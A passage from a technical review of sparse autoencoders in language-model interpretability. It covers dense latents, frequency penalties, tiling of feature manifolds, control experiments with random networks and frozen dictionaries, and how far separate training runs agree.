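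| Meaningful-word | The token's part of speech predicts whether the latent fires, with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component |

The position latents are the most straightforward. Position always has a value and is always relevant to what comes next, so it is a very clear example of a dense variable. The researchers compared each latent's direction with position in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Latents for position in the sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph boundaries.

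Meaningful-word latents, found mostly in early layers, respond to whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The AUC in this test averages the share of activating tokens that are meaningful words and the share of the remaining tokens that are not. Chance is 0.5, and many early dense latents reached about 0.8. These latents match the category only loosely. For example, in one opposite pair in layer 2, one latent fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while the other fires on function words and also on proper nouns, which the test counts as meaningful.

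Alphabet latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. Layer 25 had 114 of them, and the 21 that were dense made up 20% of the layer's dense latents. A latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, far more often than the next word starts with R, presumably because the model represents several possible continuations at once. Other alphabet latents fire much less often. One for tokens starting with "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens, which the researchers attribute to feature splitting. The 10% threshold for dense latents therefore separates some latents that have similar roles.

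One pair of opposite dense latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, but few other dense latents lie mainly within the top five components. Changing the SAE's width or L0 neither removed this pair nor produced many more like it, and no one has found a clear meaning for it.

### Latents that regulate entropy

The nullspace latents have the best-understood mechanism. A language model's last step multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix to score every possible next token, and some activation directions barely affect these scores. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than 0.2 of their encoder direction in the ten directions that affect the scores least, but 75% of those latents were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

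These directions can still affect the prediction, because a step called RMSNorm rescales the activation to a fixed size before the unembedding. Suppose the part of the activation that determines the scores has length $u$, and the model adds a perpendicular part of length $m$ that the unembedding ignores. Rescaling then multiplies every score by

$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{u^2+m^2}}$$

compared with the same activation without the added part. If there are only two candidate tokens and one leads by 3 points, it has a probability of 95%. With $m = u$, the lead shrinks to 2.1 points and the probability to 89%. The ranking is unchanged, but the prediction is less confident, so its entropy is higher.

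Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the variation along each of these latents' directions. For some latents, this changed the output entropy much more than it did for any of 50 randomly chosen latents. One opposite pair tracked the entropy closely, and removing it made predictions more confident. Holding the rescaling factor fixed eliminated most of this effect, as expected from the mechanism. Other latents in the class had almost no effect on entropy, so passing the test for the class isn't enough to explain what a latent does.

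This is good evidence that at least one dense pair reflects a dense variable the model uses. Confidence has a value on every token, and its size matters. The latents also looked meaningless based on the tokens that activated them, so a poor interpretability score would have been misleading.

### Latents whose meaning changes with the context

In the middle layers, some pairs of opposite latents fire on long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes. In a text about casinos, one latent in a layer 12 pair fired on facts about casinos and the other on a search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from press conferences. Sun and colleagues suggest that such directions work like registers, storage places whose contents depend on the context.

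The researchers tested the idea by steering Gemma toward each latent in the pair. Gemma read at least 400 tokens of text and wrote a continuation, first without steering and then steered toward each latent. To steer, they removed the pair's direction from the last token's activation and added twice the chosen latent's earlier activation in that text. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages that had activated the first latent, closer to those that had activated the second, or unclear.

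The researchers counted how often steering moved the verdict in the intended direction, among cases where the verdict differed from the unsteered one. If steering changed topics at random, the figure would be about 50%. One layer 13 pair reached 81.5% and one layer 12 pair reached 76.5%. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw passages from the same text, but 53% to 80% when it saw passages from other texts.

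The experiment shows that these directions influence the topic, but it is weaker evidence that they act as registers. A latent with a single abstract meaning, such as "the main subject rather than a side detail", could produce the same result. Increasing its activation in a text about casinos would make the model write about casinos, and examples from other texts would not help the judge recognise that. When a language model described one of these latents from unrelated texts, its explanations were indeed vague, such as references to a specific named thing within a broader category. Sun and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an abstract meaning that people find hard to interpret.

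### How far the evidence reaches

Dense latents change with depth in the model. The share of latents that are dense is stable between layers 5 and 23 and rises in the last two layers, where alphabet and nullspace latents appear. The subspace spanned by the densest latents is similar across layers 0 to 4 and again across layers 10 to 22, while subspaces spanned by 100 randomly chosen sparse latents hardly overlap between layers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because two random samples of 100 from about 16,000 latents would have few features in common even if both layers had identical dictionaries.

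The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents in the whole model. The interpretation is also based mainly on one model, one type of SAE, and one width and sparsity setting per layer.

"Interpretable dense features", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), provides some independent support. It examines a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, which predicts the outputs of a model's layers instead of reconstructing one layer's activations. Brian Chen and Josh Batson found plausible meanings for six of the ten densest latents. Many of these related to grammar or tokenization, such as one each for content words, commas and newlines.

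Anthropic's researchers were a little surprised to find dense latents, since a dictionary of that size has ample room to split them. Their presence is evidence against the idea that a wide dictionary will always compose or divide a frequent variable, though ten latents are a small sample. The researchers found no opposite pairs. The two latents closest to opposites in meaning, one for places where a sentence might end and one for places where it probably won't, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Opposite pairs may therefore depend on the task of reconstructing activations. Not every frequent latent stands for a variable that always has an informative value, since a latent for commas is frequent only because commas are common.

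### Penalising frequent latents

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs to avoid dense latents. They had noticed that latents that fire often tend to be harder to interpret, and that an ordinary L0 penalty doesn't specifically discourage them. The average L0 is the sum over latents of $p_i$, the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as fifty that each fire on 1%.

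Their new penalty adds a charge that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to constants, it is

$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the additional charge equals the ordinary one. Rare latents cost about as much as before. The researchers preferred this to a purely quadratic penalty, which would charge rare latents too little and leave an SAE with few latents that are either very common or very rare.

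They tried it on JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Dense latents largely disappeared. For a given L0, the reconstructions were only slightly worse than those of a standard JumpReLU SAE and still compared well with those of TopK and Gated SAEs.

To compare interpretability, the team had a language model describe each latent and then predict its activations from the description. They weighted the scores by how often each latent fires. Otherwise an SAE could score well by filling most of its dictionary with latents for specific word pairs and relying on a few unreadable dense ones for most of the reconstruction. With this weighting, SAEs trained with the new penalty usually scored higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0.

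Smith and colleagues weren't sure that this was progress. Dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody has yet understood, and the penalty might only break them into rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret. This is a serious concern because the penalty is lower for rarer latents even when their combined L0 is the same. With $p_0 = 0.1$, it is 6 for an opposite pair in which each latent fires on half of all tokens, but only 1.5 for twenty latents that each fire on 5%.

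A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that describes the penalty, raised the same problem. Dense latents could be the axes of a dense subspace, and splitting them would then raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's features. The researchers agreed this was plausible. One of them defended the approach, arguing that improvised training methods often work well in machine learning, provided the evaluation measures what matters. The commenter replied that automatic interpretability scores don't reliably measure what matters.

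The entropy latents support the commenter's view. Training with a penalty that removes dense latents may be worthwhile if the aim is a readable list for exploring a model. But the absence of dense latents after such training is no evidence about whether the network has dense variables.

### Tiling a circle

A penalty on frequency isn't the only reason for an SAE to divide a continuous variable. For a variable that lies on a circle, such as the day of the week, the ordinary L1 penalty already favours more and narrower latents. If the SAE reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest of $n$ evenly spaced atoms, the average L1 is

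$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

| Atoms on the circle | Average L1 | Similarity of neighbouring atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.97 |

The first four atoms form two opposite pairs and already describe the circle perfectly. Further atoms add no information, but each lowers the penalty by less than the one before. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. The latents spread out in this way, and the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of them.

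The word "manifold" here means a curved, low-dimensional set of values that one feature can take. Michaud and colleagues worry that a common manifold could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In their model, the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as

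$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

so an ever larger share of the dictionary goes to features it has already found.

Even one manifold could greatly reduce the number of features an SAE finds. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple on-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A rough calculation gives a similar number. The SAE should keep adding latents to the manifold until another one would reduce the loss less than a latent for a new feature would. This happens when $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)} = i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of latents on the manifold and $i$ is the number of features found. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $n$ about 97 million, $i$ is 2.9 million.

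The researchers measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 on spheres in six to eight dimensions. They estimate an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7 from the firing frequencies of Gemma Scope latents, although tiling and absorption could distort those frequencies. These values would put real SAEs in the bad regime. But every point on a sphere is the same distance from the centre, whereas real features usually vary in strength.

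When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, apparently because they learned pairs of latents pointing in opposite directions. The encoder is a likely reason, because a ReLU latent needs a negative bias to fire only on a short arc. This bias subtracts the same amount from weak and strong activations, so the latent can't reproduce both accurately. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument that manifolds don't seriously harm real SAEs. But they tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK encoder chooses latents by direction, so varying strength shouldn't prevent it from tiling the feature when $k$ is too small for opposite pairs to cover it.

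They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope SAEs, where tightly packed tiles should have very similar atoms. Few latents had a very similar neighbour. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. This counts against very fine tiling, but neighbouring atoms on a circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only when there are about 26 of them. Seven latents for the days of the week would have neighbours at 0.62, so this test would miss them.

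### Curved variables in Llama

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for coarser tiling in a real model. They collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that varied one quantity at a time, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The activations lay along lines for temperatures and ages, around a circle for days of the week, and along a helix for years. The model also appears to use this geometry, because when the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for one range of values to the average for the next, the words it predicted changed smoothly.

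They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent such a manifold. It captures the manifold if a small fixed group of atoms spans all of it, as two opposite pairs do for a circle. It shatters the manifold if separate latents fire on nearly disjoint pieces. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many latents overlap and no small group of them is enough to represent the manifold. In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best when $k$, the number of latents that can fire at once, was about four. A smaller $k$ led to shattering and a larger $k$ led to dilution.

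On Llama, the researchers trained five types of SAE with $k$ or the equivalent between 64 and 256. For each manifold, they picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of its variance they explained together. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs were in the diluted regime. Individual latents responded smoothly to limited, overlapping ranges of values, like neurons tuned to particular orientations.

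Years are an exception to simple tiling. Most SAEs learned latents for the last digit, which fire every ten years, alongside latents for the decade. About 30 such latents could replace separate latents for each of the 199 years in the dataset, so this is closer to a factored dictionary than a composed one. But Llama's tokenizer splits a year such as 1987 into "198" and "7", and the activations come from the last token, so the latents for the last digit may partly be detecting that token.

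If a manifold's latents are scattered through the dictionary, an analyst has to find out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use a model from physics, the Ising model, that describes the joint pattern of on and off latents:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Each $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ accounts for any direct tendency of latents $i$ and $j$ to fire together or apart. Latents that capture a manifold together should have positive couplings, latents that shatter it should have negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture of both.

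In a small test with three latents for each of three concepts, the couplings grouped the latents correctly, but similarity between atoms did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered the known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers nevertheless call such grouping unreliable, because latents with mixed selectivity blur the pattern. Dense variables are also difficult because the two latents of an opposite pair never fire together. They should therefore have a negative coupling, as two tiles do, and only their directions show that they cover a single line.

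### Information in a latent's strength

Like many other analyses of SAEs, the Ising model records only whether a latent fires, which discards most of what a dense latent for position or entropy conveys. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small transformer that copies two tokens in order. The network represents order through the relative strength of the two tokens' features, without a separate feature for it. In simplified form, "A then B" could be $1\,\mathbf{a} + 0.5\,\mathbf{b}$ and "B then A" could be $0.5\,\mathbf{a} + 1\,\mathbf{b}$, with the same two features active in both cases.

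One latent in an SAE trained on this network had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the network attended to the first token than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling that one latent's activation swapped the order of 49.8% of all outputs, and of 77.8% of those where it was active. A label such as "on for these inputs" would therefore leave out the relation encoded in the latent's strength. Because the network is a toy, this shows only that graded latents can occur and affect behaviour, and it's unclear how common they are in language models.

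### When tiling looks like splitting

As a dictionary grows, a latent for the weekend might give way to latents for Saturday and Sunday, and later to latents for Saturday morning and Saturday night. Each has a sensible name and fires on part of the original latent's range. If the model represents time of the week as a position on a circle, the larger SAE has only divided the same two-dimensional variable more finely. In that case, an analyst who called this feature splitting might wrongly conclude that the larger SAE had found more specific features. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such tiling explains part of the splitting that other researchers have reported.

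The usual comparisons between dictionaries don't separate these cases well. Suppose an SAE goes from four atoms on a circle to eight. Each new atom lies halfway between two old ones and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both. The stitching analysis by Leask and colleagues would count it as a latent that repeats information from the smaller SAE, and would not distinguish it from a conjunction of two perpendicular features. If the SAE goes from eight atoms to 24, every old atom has a close match in the larger dictionary, so it would pass Peng and colleagues' cosine test for persistence. But its match would fire on only about a third as many inputs, so the correlation between their activations would be roughly $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, below the study's threshold of 0.7.

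The number of dimensions is more informative. Twenty-four tiles of a circle all lie in one plane, whereas 24 independent subtypes would usually need many more dimensions. Tiles also have a natural order, and neighbouring tiles fire on overlapping ranges. An analyst can take all the latents that replaced a broader one, measure how many dimensions their atoms span, and check whether their responses overlap in sequence. A low dimension count wouldn't prove that the latents tile a continuous variable, because a thousand animals described by fifty attributes would also occupy only fifty dimensions. But it would show that the growing number of latents is not a count of separate directions in the network.

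## Controls with random networks, surrogate data and repeated training

A TopK SAE with $k = 32$ activates 32 latents on every input, even if the input is pure noise. The sparsity of its latents is a setting, so it is not evidence about the network. Readable latents are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a latent can follow recurring words and topics in the text even if the network has learned nothing. A control repeats the analysis on something that lacks the property in question, to see how much of the result remains.

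### Networks with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs trained on randomised versions of the same models.

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Initial | All weights, as they were before Pythia's training began |
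| Re-randomised | All weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained vectors for each token kept |
| Noise control | The input only: a trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs |

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and then used each description to distinguish tokens that activated the latent from tokens that didn't. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality showed a broadly similar pattern.

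Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, so most latents responded to one token or a few. A latent that responds only to the word "small" is easy to describe, which explains how a random network can get a high score.

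The researchers offer two explanations for why random networks produce such latents. The first is that the input is already sparse, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and random weights preserve this sparsity. If $x = Az$ with sparse $z$, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WA)z$, which has the same sparse variables along new directions. The second is that random networks make their inputs sparser. In tests with toy data and word vectors, SAEs needed less activity to reconstruct the inputs after these had passed through a small random network, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

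An earlier, informal experiment seemed to suggest the opposite. In the discussion of the model that draws animals, a researcher reported training SAEs on the MLP layers of Pythia-70M with random weights. The best latents responded to single tokens, but most fired on over 10% of tokens without any obvious pattern. When the researcher kept the trained embeddings, some latents responded to groups such as "make", "makes" and "making".

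The two results conflict less than they appear to. Both experiments found single-token latents, and the sparsity setting alone could account for the dense latents in the informal experiment. Heap and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M had 32,768 latents, of which 32 fired on each token, so at most 320 of them, or 1%, could fire on over 10% of tokens. If most latents in the informal experiment fired that often, its SAEs must have had more than 5% of their latents active on average. Pythia-70M is also the smallest model Heap and colleagues tested, and its randomised versions scored relatively low. They studied the residual stream, the running sum passed between layers, which carries the token's own vector directly.

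Random networks are a good control for testing whether a latent depends on training, but they are a poor control for testing whether the network's code is sparse. Suppose SAEs found "giraffe" and "elephant" in the trained drawing model and only single tokens in a random copy. This would show that the animal latents depend on something the model learned, but what it learned could still be fifty dense variables. The comparison also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts may not be sparse in the input the way words are.

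### Surrogate data without sparse structure

Another control leaves the network alone and replaces its activations. If the real activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, we can generate

$$\tilde{x} = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The surrogate has the same principal components as the real data but no sparse features. We then train an SAE on each dataset and compare the variance explained at equal width and L0. If the real activations are easier to reconstruct, they must contain structure beyond their covariance.

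This structure need not be sparse. One example has two independent variables of equal variance on perpendicular directions, and an SAE with four atoms at right angles and one active latent. The best possible results are as follows.

| Distribution of the variables | Variance explained | Gaussian surrogate | Best atoms represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 100% | 82% | Combinations |
| Uniform | 87.5% | 82% | Combinations |
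| Laplace | 87.5% | 82% | Single variables |
| Gaussian | 82% | 82% | Nothing in particular |

The two-valued variables have the largest gap, even though they are as dense as variables can be. Uniform and Laplace variables produce identical gaps, although the SAE mixes the variables in one case and separates them in the other. A gap is therefore evidence against a Gaussian code, but it doesn't distinguish sparse features from conjunctions. If there is no gap, the variables may be dense and Gaussian, or so many sparse features may be active at once that their sum looks Gaussian, or the SAE may have failed to find the structure.

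Published uses of such surrogates are rare. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on toy data with 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions and on Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. The SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data equally well. The gap was smaller for GloVe word vectors, an older way of representing words as numbers. Matching only the mean and standard deviation is a weaker control than matching the full covariance, because some of the gap may come from correlations that the surrogate lacks. The gap nearly closed after both kinds of toy data passed through a random network, so a test on a deep layer might miss sparse structure that was obvious in the input.

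### Dictionaries that cannot learn

It is also possible to keep the real activations and handicap the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose decoder or encoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In a milder version, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active latents, JumpReLU SAEs explained these shares of the variance:

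| SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% |
| Atoms kept near their random start | 79% |
| Encoder frozen | 60% |
| Decoder frozen | 58% |

On other measures, the handicapped SAEs came closer to the trained ones. The best of them scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing latents. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

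The milder version still lets atoms move substantially toward real features. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular part of length 0.6 that can point anywhere, so it could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen SAEs are a cleaner control, and they did much worse than trained SAEs at reconstruction and somewhat worse at editing. They still matched trained SAEs on some concept-detection tests, probably because a dictionary with 73,728 latents contains a few that correlate with almost any concept.

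*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the frozen decoder as a routine baseline for vectors that describe places on Earth. On one set of 64-dimensional vectors, with about 16 active latents, the frozen decoder explained 77.5% of the variance and the best trained SAE explained 97.3%. Sixteen principal components explained 69.6%. ICA explained exactly the same share because it used the same 16-dimensional subspace, so the reconstruction score does not measure whether ICA chose better axes within that subspace. This is a serious limitation if the variables are dense, because the choice of axes is then the main question.

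Beating a random dictionary doesn't show that the learned atoms are right either. *Sparse but Wrong* showed that an SAE with too few active latents can reconstruct better than the true dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on data with 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at once. A BatchTopK SAE explained about two-thirds of the variance but matched only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of all the features.

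### Geometry that random directions already have

A dictionary's geometry needs a baseline as well. When $M$ atoms share $n$ dimensions, with $M$ larger than $n$, a linear readout of one atom's activation picks up some of the others. The average squared interference can't be lower than

$$\frac{M-n}{n(M-1)}$$

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that random directions also come close to this floor. Researchers have taken such closeness as a sign that training finds an efficient arrangement. In seven random dictionaries, the interference under the best linear readout was at most 0.05% above the floor. In all 40 trained matrices they examined, including 24 SAE dictionaries, it was 0.55% to 20% above the floor.

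The distance depends only on how evenly the atoms cover the space. Several copies of the same set of perpendicular axes therefore reach the floor exactly, although no readout could distinguish a copy from its original. The distance also does not detect composition. If a fifty-dimensional layer carries fifty binary variables on perpendicular axes, the factored dictionary and every dictionary of equal-sized blocks cover the space perfectly evenly, so they all reach the floor exactly.

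Borobia and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on the small language model SmolLM2-135M with SAEs trained on a random copy of it. In all ten layers, the dictionaries for the random copy were closer to the floor than those for the trained model, at only 0.38% to 0.65% above it. Uneven coverage therefore seems to reflect something the model learned, although the evidence comes from a single pair of models. The unevenness could come from sparse features that cluster together or from dense variables that attract many atoms.

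### Knockoffs for individual latents

Random networks and frozen dictionaries test an SAE as a whole, but an analyst often wants to know which latents matter for a particular task. With 32,768 latents, a test that wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant ones would accept over 300 by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each latent with an artificial counterpart.

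A knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but it is generated without looking at the labels, so it adds no information about them. A classifier receives both sets and predicts the label. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ are the weights it gives to latent $j$ and its knockoff, the latent's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

An irrelevant latent is as likely to rank below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. The method uses this estimate to set a threshold so that, on average, false discoveries make up at most a chosen share of the selected latents.

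Enkhbayar used this method to test which of the 512 most active latents in a Pythia-70M SAE carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. With a limit of 10% false discoveries, it selected 129. That limit is only approximately guaranteed, because the knockoffs were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, while SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. A latent can also fail the test because its signal is weak or because other latents already provide the same information, so the result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal.

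Knockoffs test whether a latent helps predict a label, so a latent can pass even if it captures only a fragment of a dense variable. For example, if a network represents sentiment on a continuous scale and the SAE divides that scale among ten latents, all ten could pass. Seven of the ten highest-scoring latents in this experiment fired on more than half of the inputs.

### How far training runs agree

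Retraining an SAE from a different random start is a simple way to check whether its latents depend on that start. Earlier comparisons had found over 90% agreement for narrow SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less with TopK SAEs. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M and 30% of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B.

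More runs matched some of the remaining latents, but across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one run still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in another run was almost unrelated to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

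In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied that much better agreement is possible, reporting an average absolute similarity between paired atoms of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. Part of the apparent disagreement may come from using an average instead of a threshold. If 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.55, the average would be 0.79, even though 40% of the latents would fail the 0.7 threshold.

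Their theoretical argument relies on conditions much like those of Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, under which two TopK SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly must learn the same dictionary. In a synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at once, a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features and an L1 SAE had 0.63. The 0.63 is probably close to chance, since the nearest of 16 random directions in eight dimensions typically has an absolute similarity of about 0.68 (pairing one-to-one lowers this a little). But the theorem assumes the sparse code that an analyst would like to establish.

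On real activations, L1 SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, along with repeated runs of other types. They call a latent stable if a similar one appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%.

| SAE type and active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
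|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK, 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK, 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK, 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Longer training reduced the unstable share of the TopK latents, but this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even stronger effect of $k$. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but almost none at $k = 256$. Statistics from a single run could predict fairly well which latents would be stable, so analysts may not always need to train several SAEs.

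### Disagreement within a shared subspace

The rotation ambiguity of Gaussian variables should cause some disagreement between runs, because each run can learn different axes for the same subspace. If every run learns two latents pointing in opposite directions along each of its axes, the chance that a latent has a match in another run with a similarity of at least 0.7 depends on the dimension of the subspace.

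| Dimensions of the subspace | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | Under 1% |

Arbitrary axes always pass the test in two dimensions, because no direction is more than 45 degrees from the nearest latent, but almost none pass in twenty dimensions. The subspace itself should reappear in every run, as it did for dense latents.

Two training runs can also return different atoms for the same binary variables if each run pairs the variables arbitrarily. Atoms for "blue square" and "blue and large" have a similarity of only 0.5, so atoms match across runs only when both runs form the same pair, which happens about 2% of the time with fifty variables.

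Gerasimov and colleagues found the predicted geometry in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and the main directions they spanned in one run also accounted for those in other runs. But the unstable latents fired on only 0.18% of tokens on average, less than half as often as the stable ones. They mostly responded to things like word fragments and punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. They are therefore a poor match for a few dense variables that the network relies on. Paulo and Belrose also found that rare latents tend to be unshared, although a sizeable group of their unshared latents fired often and would fit a dense subspace better.

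A synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows that sparse features can produce the same pattern of a stable subspace with unstable latents. They placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane, and activated eight at a time. The SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80 features in every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane, each active on just 8% of inputs, reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself was recognisable across runs. This pattern therefore indicates that the dictionary is ambiguous in that subspace, and crowded sparse features explain it as well as dense variables do.

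Latents can also differ between runs for reasons unrelated to a shared subspace. Paulo and Belrose point out that the training objective has many local optima, so two runs can settle in different ones. If the dictionary is too small for all the rare features, different runs may also learn different subsets of them. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, which had learned nothing, few latents were stable, although the latents' descriptions could still score well. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so runs could differ in which tokens they represented or how they grouped them.

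A latent that seems to be missing from one run may be absent or only expressed differently. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests this for attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another and the model's output. For two SAEs that differed only in the order of their training data, translating each latent into a single partner reproduced 35% of a graph's squared size, while translating it into a sparse combination of latents reproduced 64%. Between SAEs with different random starts, a related score rose from 0.25 with one target latent to 0.57 with 32. Much of the apparently missing information is therefore present in the other dictionary, spread over many latents. Either a rotated dense subspace or a feature that only one run splits would have this effect.

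Agreement between training runs also doesn't prove that the underlying features are sparse. For two uniform variables, the L1 penalty favours the diagonals on every run, so SAEs from different runs can learn the same dictionary of directions that mix the two variables.

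## Tests for additive and conjunctive structure

Whether a layer only adds up the contributions of its variables or also stores their combinations is a question about the activations themselves. A researcher who can vary the inputs can answer much of it without an SAE. Repeated training and random baselines can't answer it, because they test how far a dictionary depends on chance.

### Four objects and one extra term

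Let $c$ be +1 for blue and −1 for red, let $s$ be +1 for a square and −1 for a triangle, and let a layer represent each object as

$$x(c,s) = c\,u + s\,v + g\,cs\,w$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The number $g$ sets the strength of the interaction between colour and shape. With $g = 0$, the four objects are the corners of a rectangle (here a square) in a plane, and with $g$ above 0 they form a tetrahedron.

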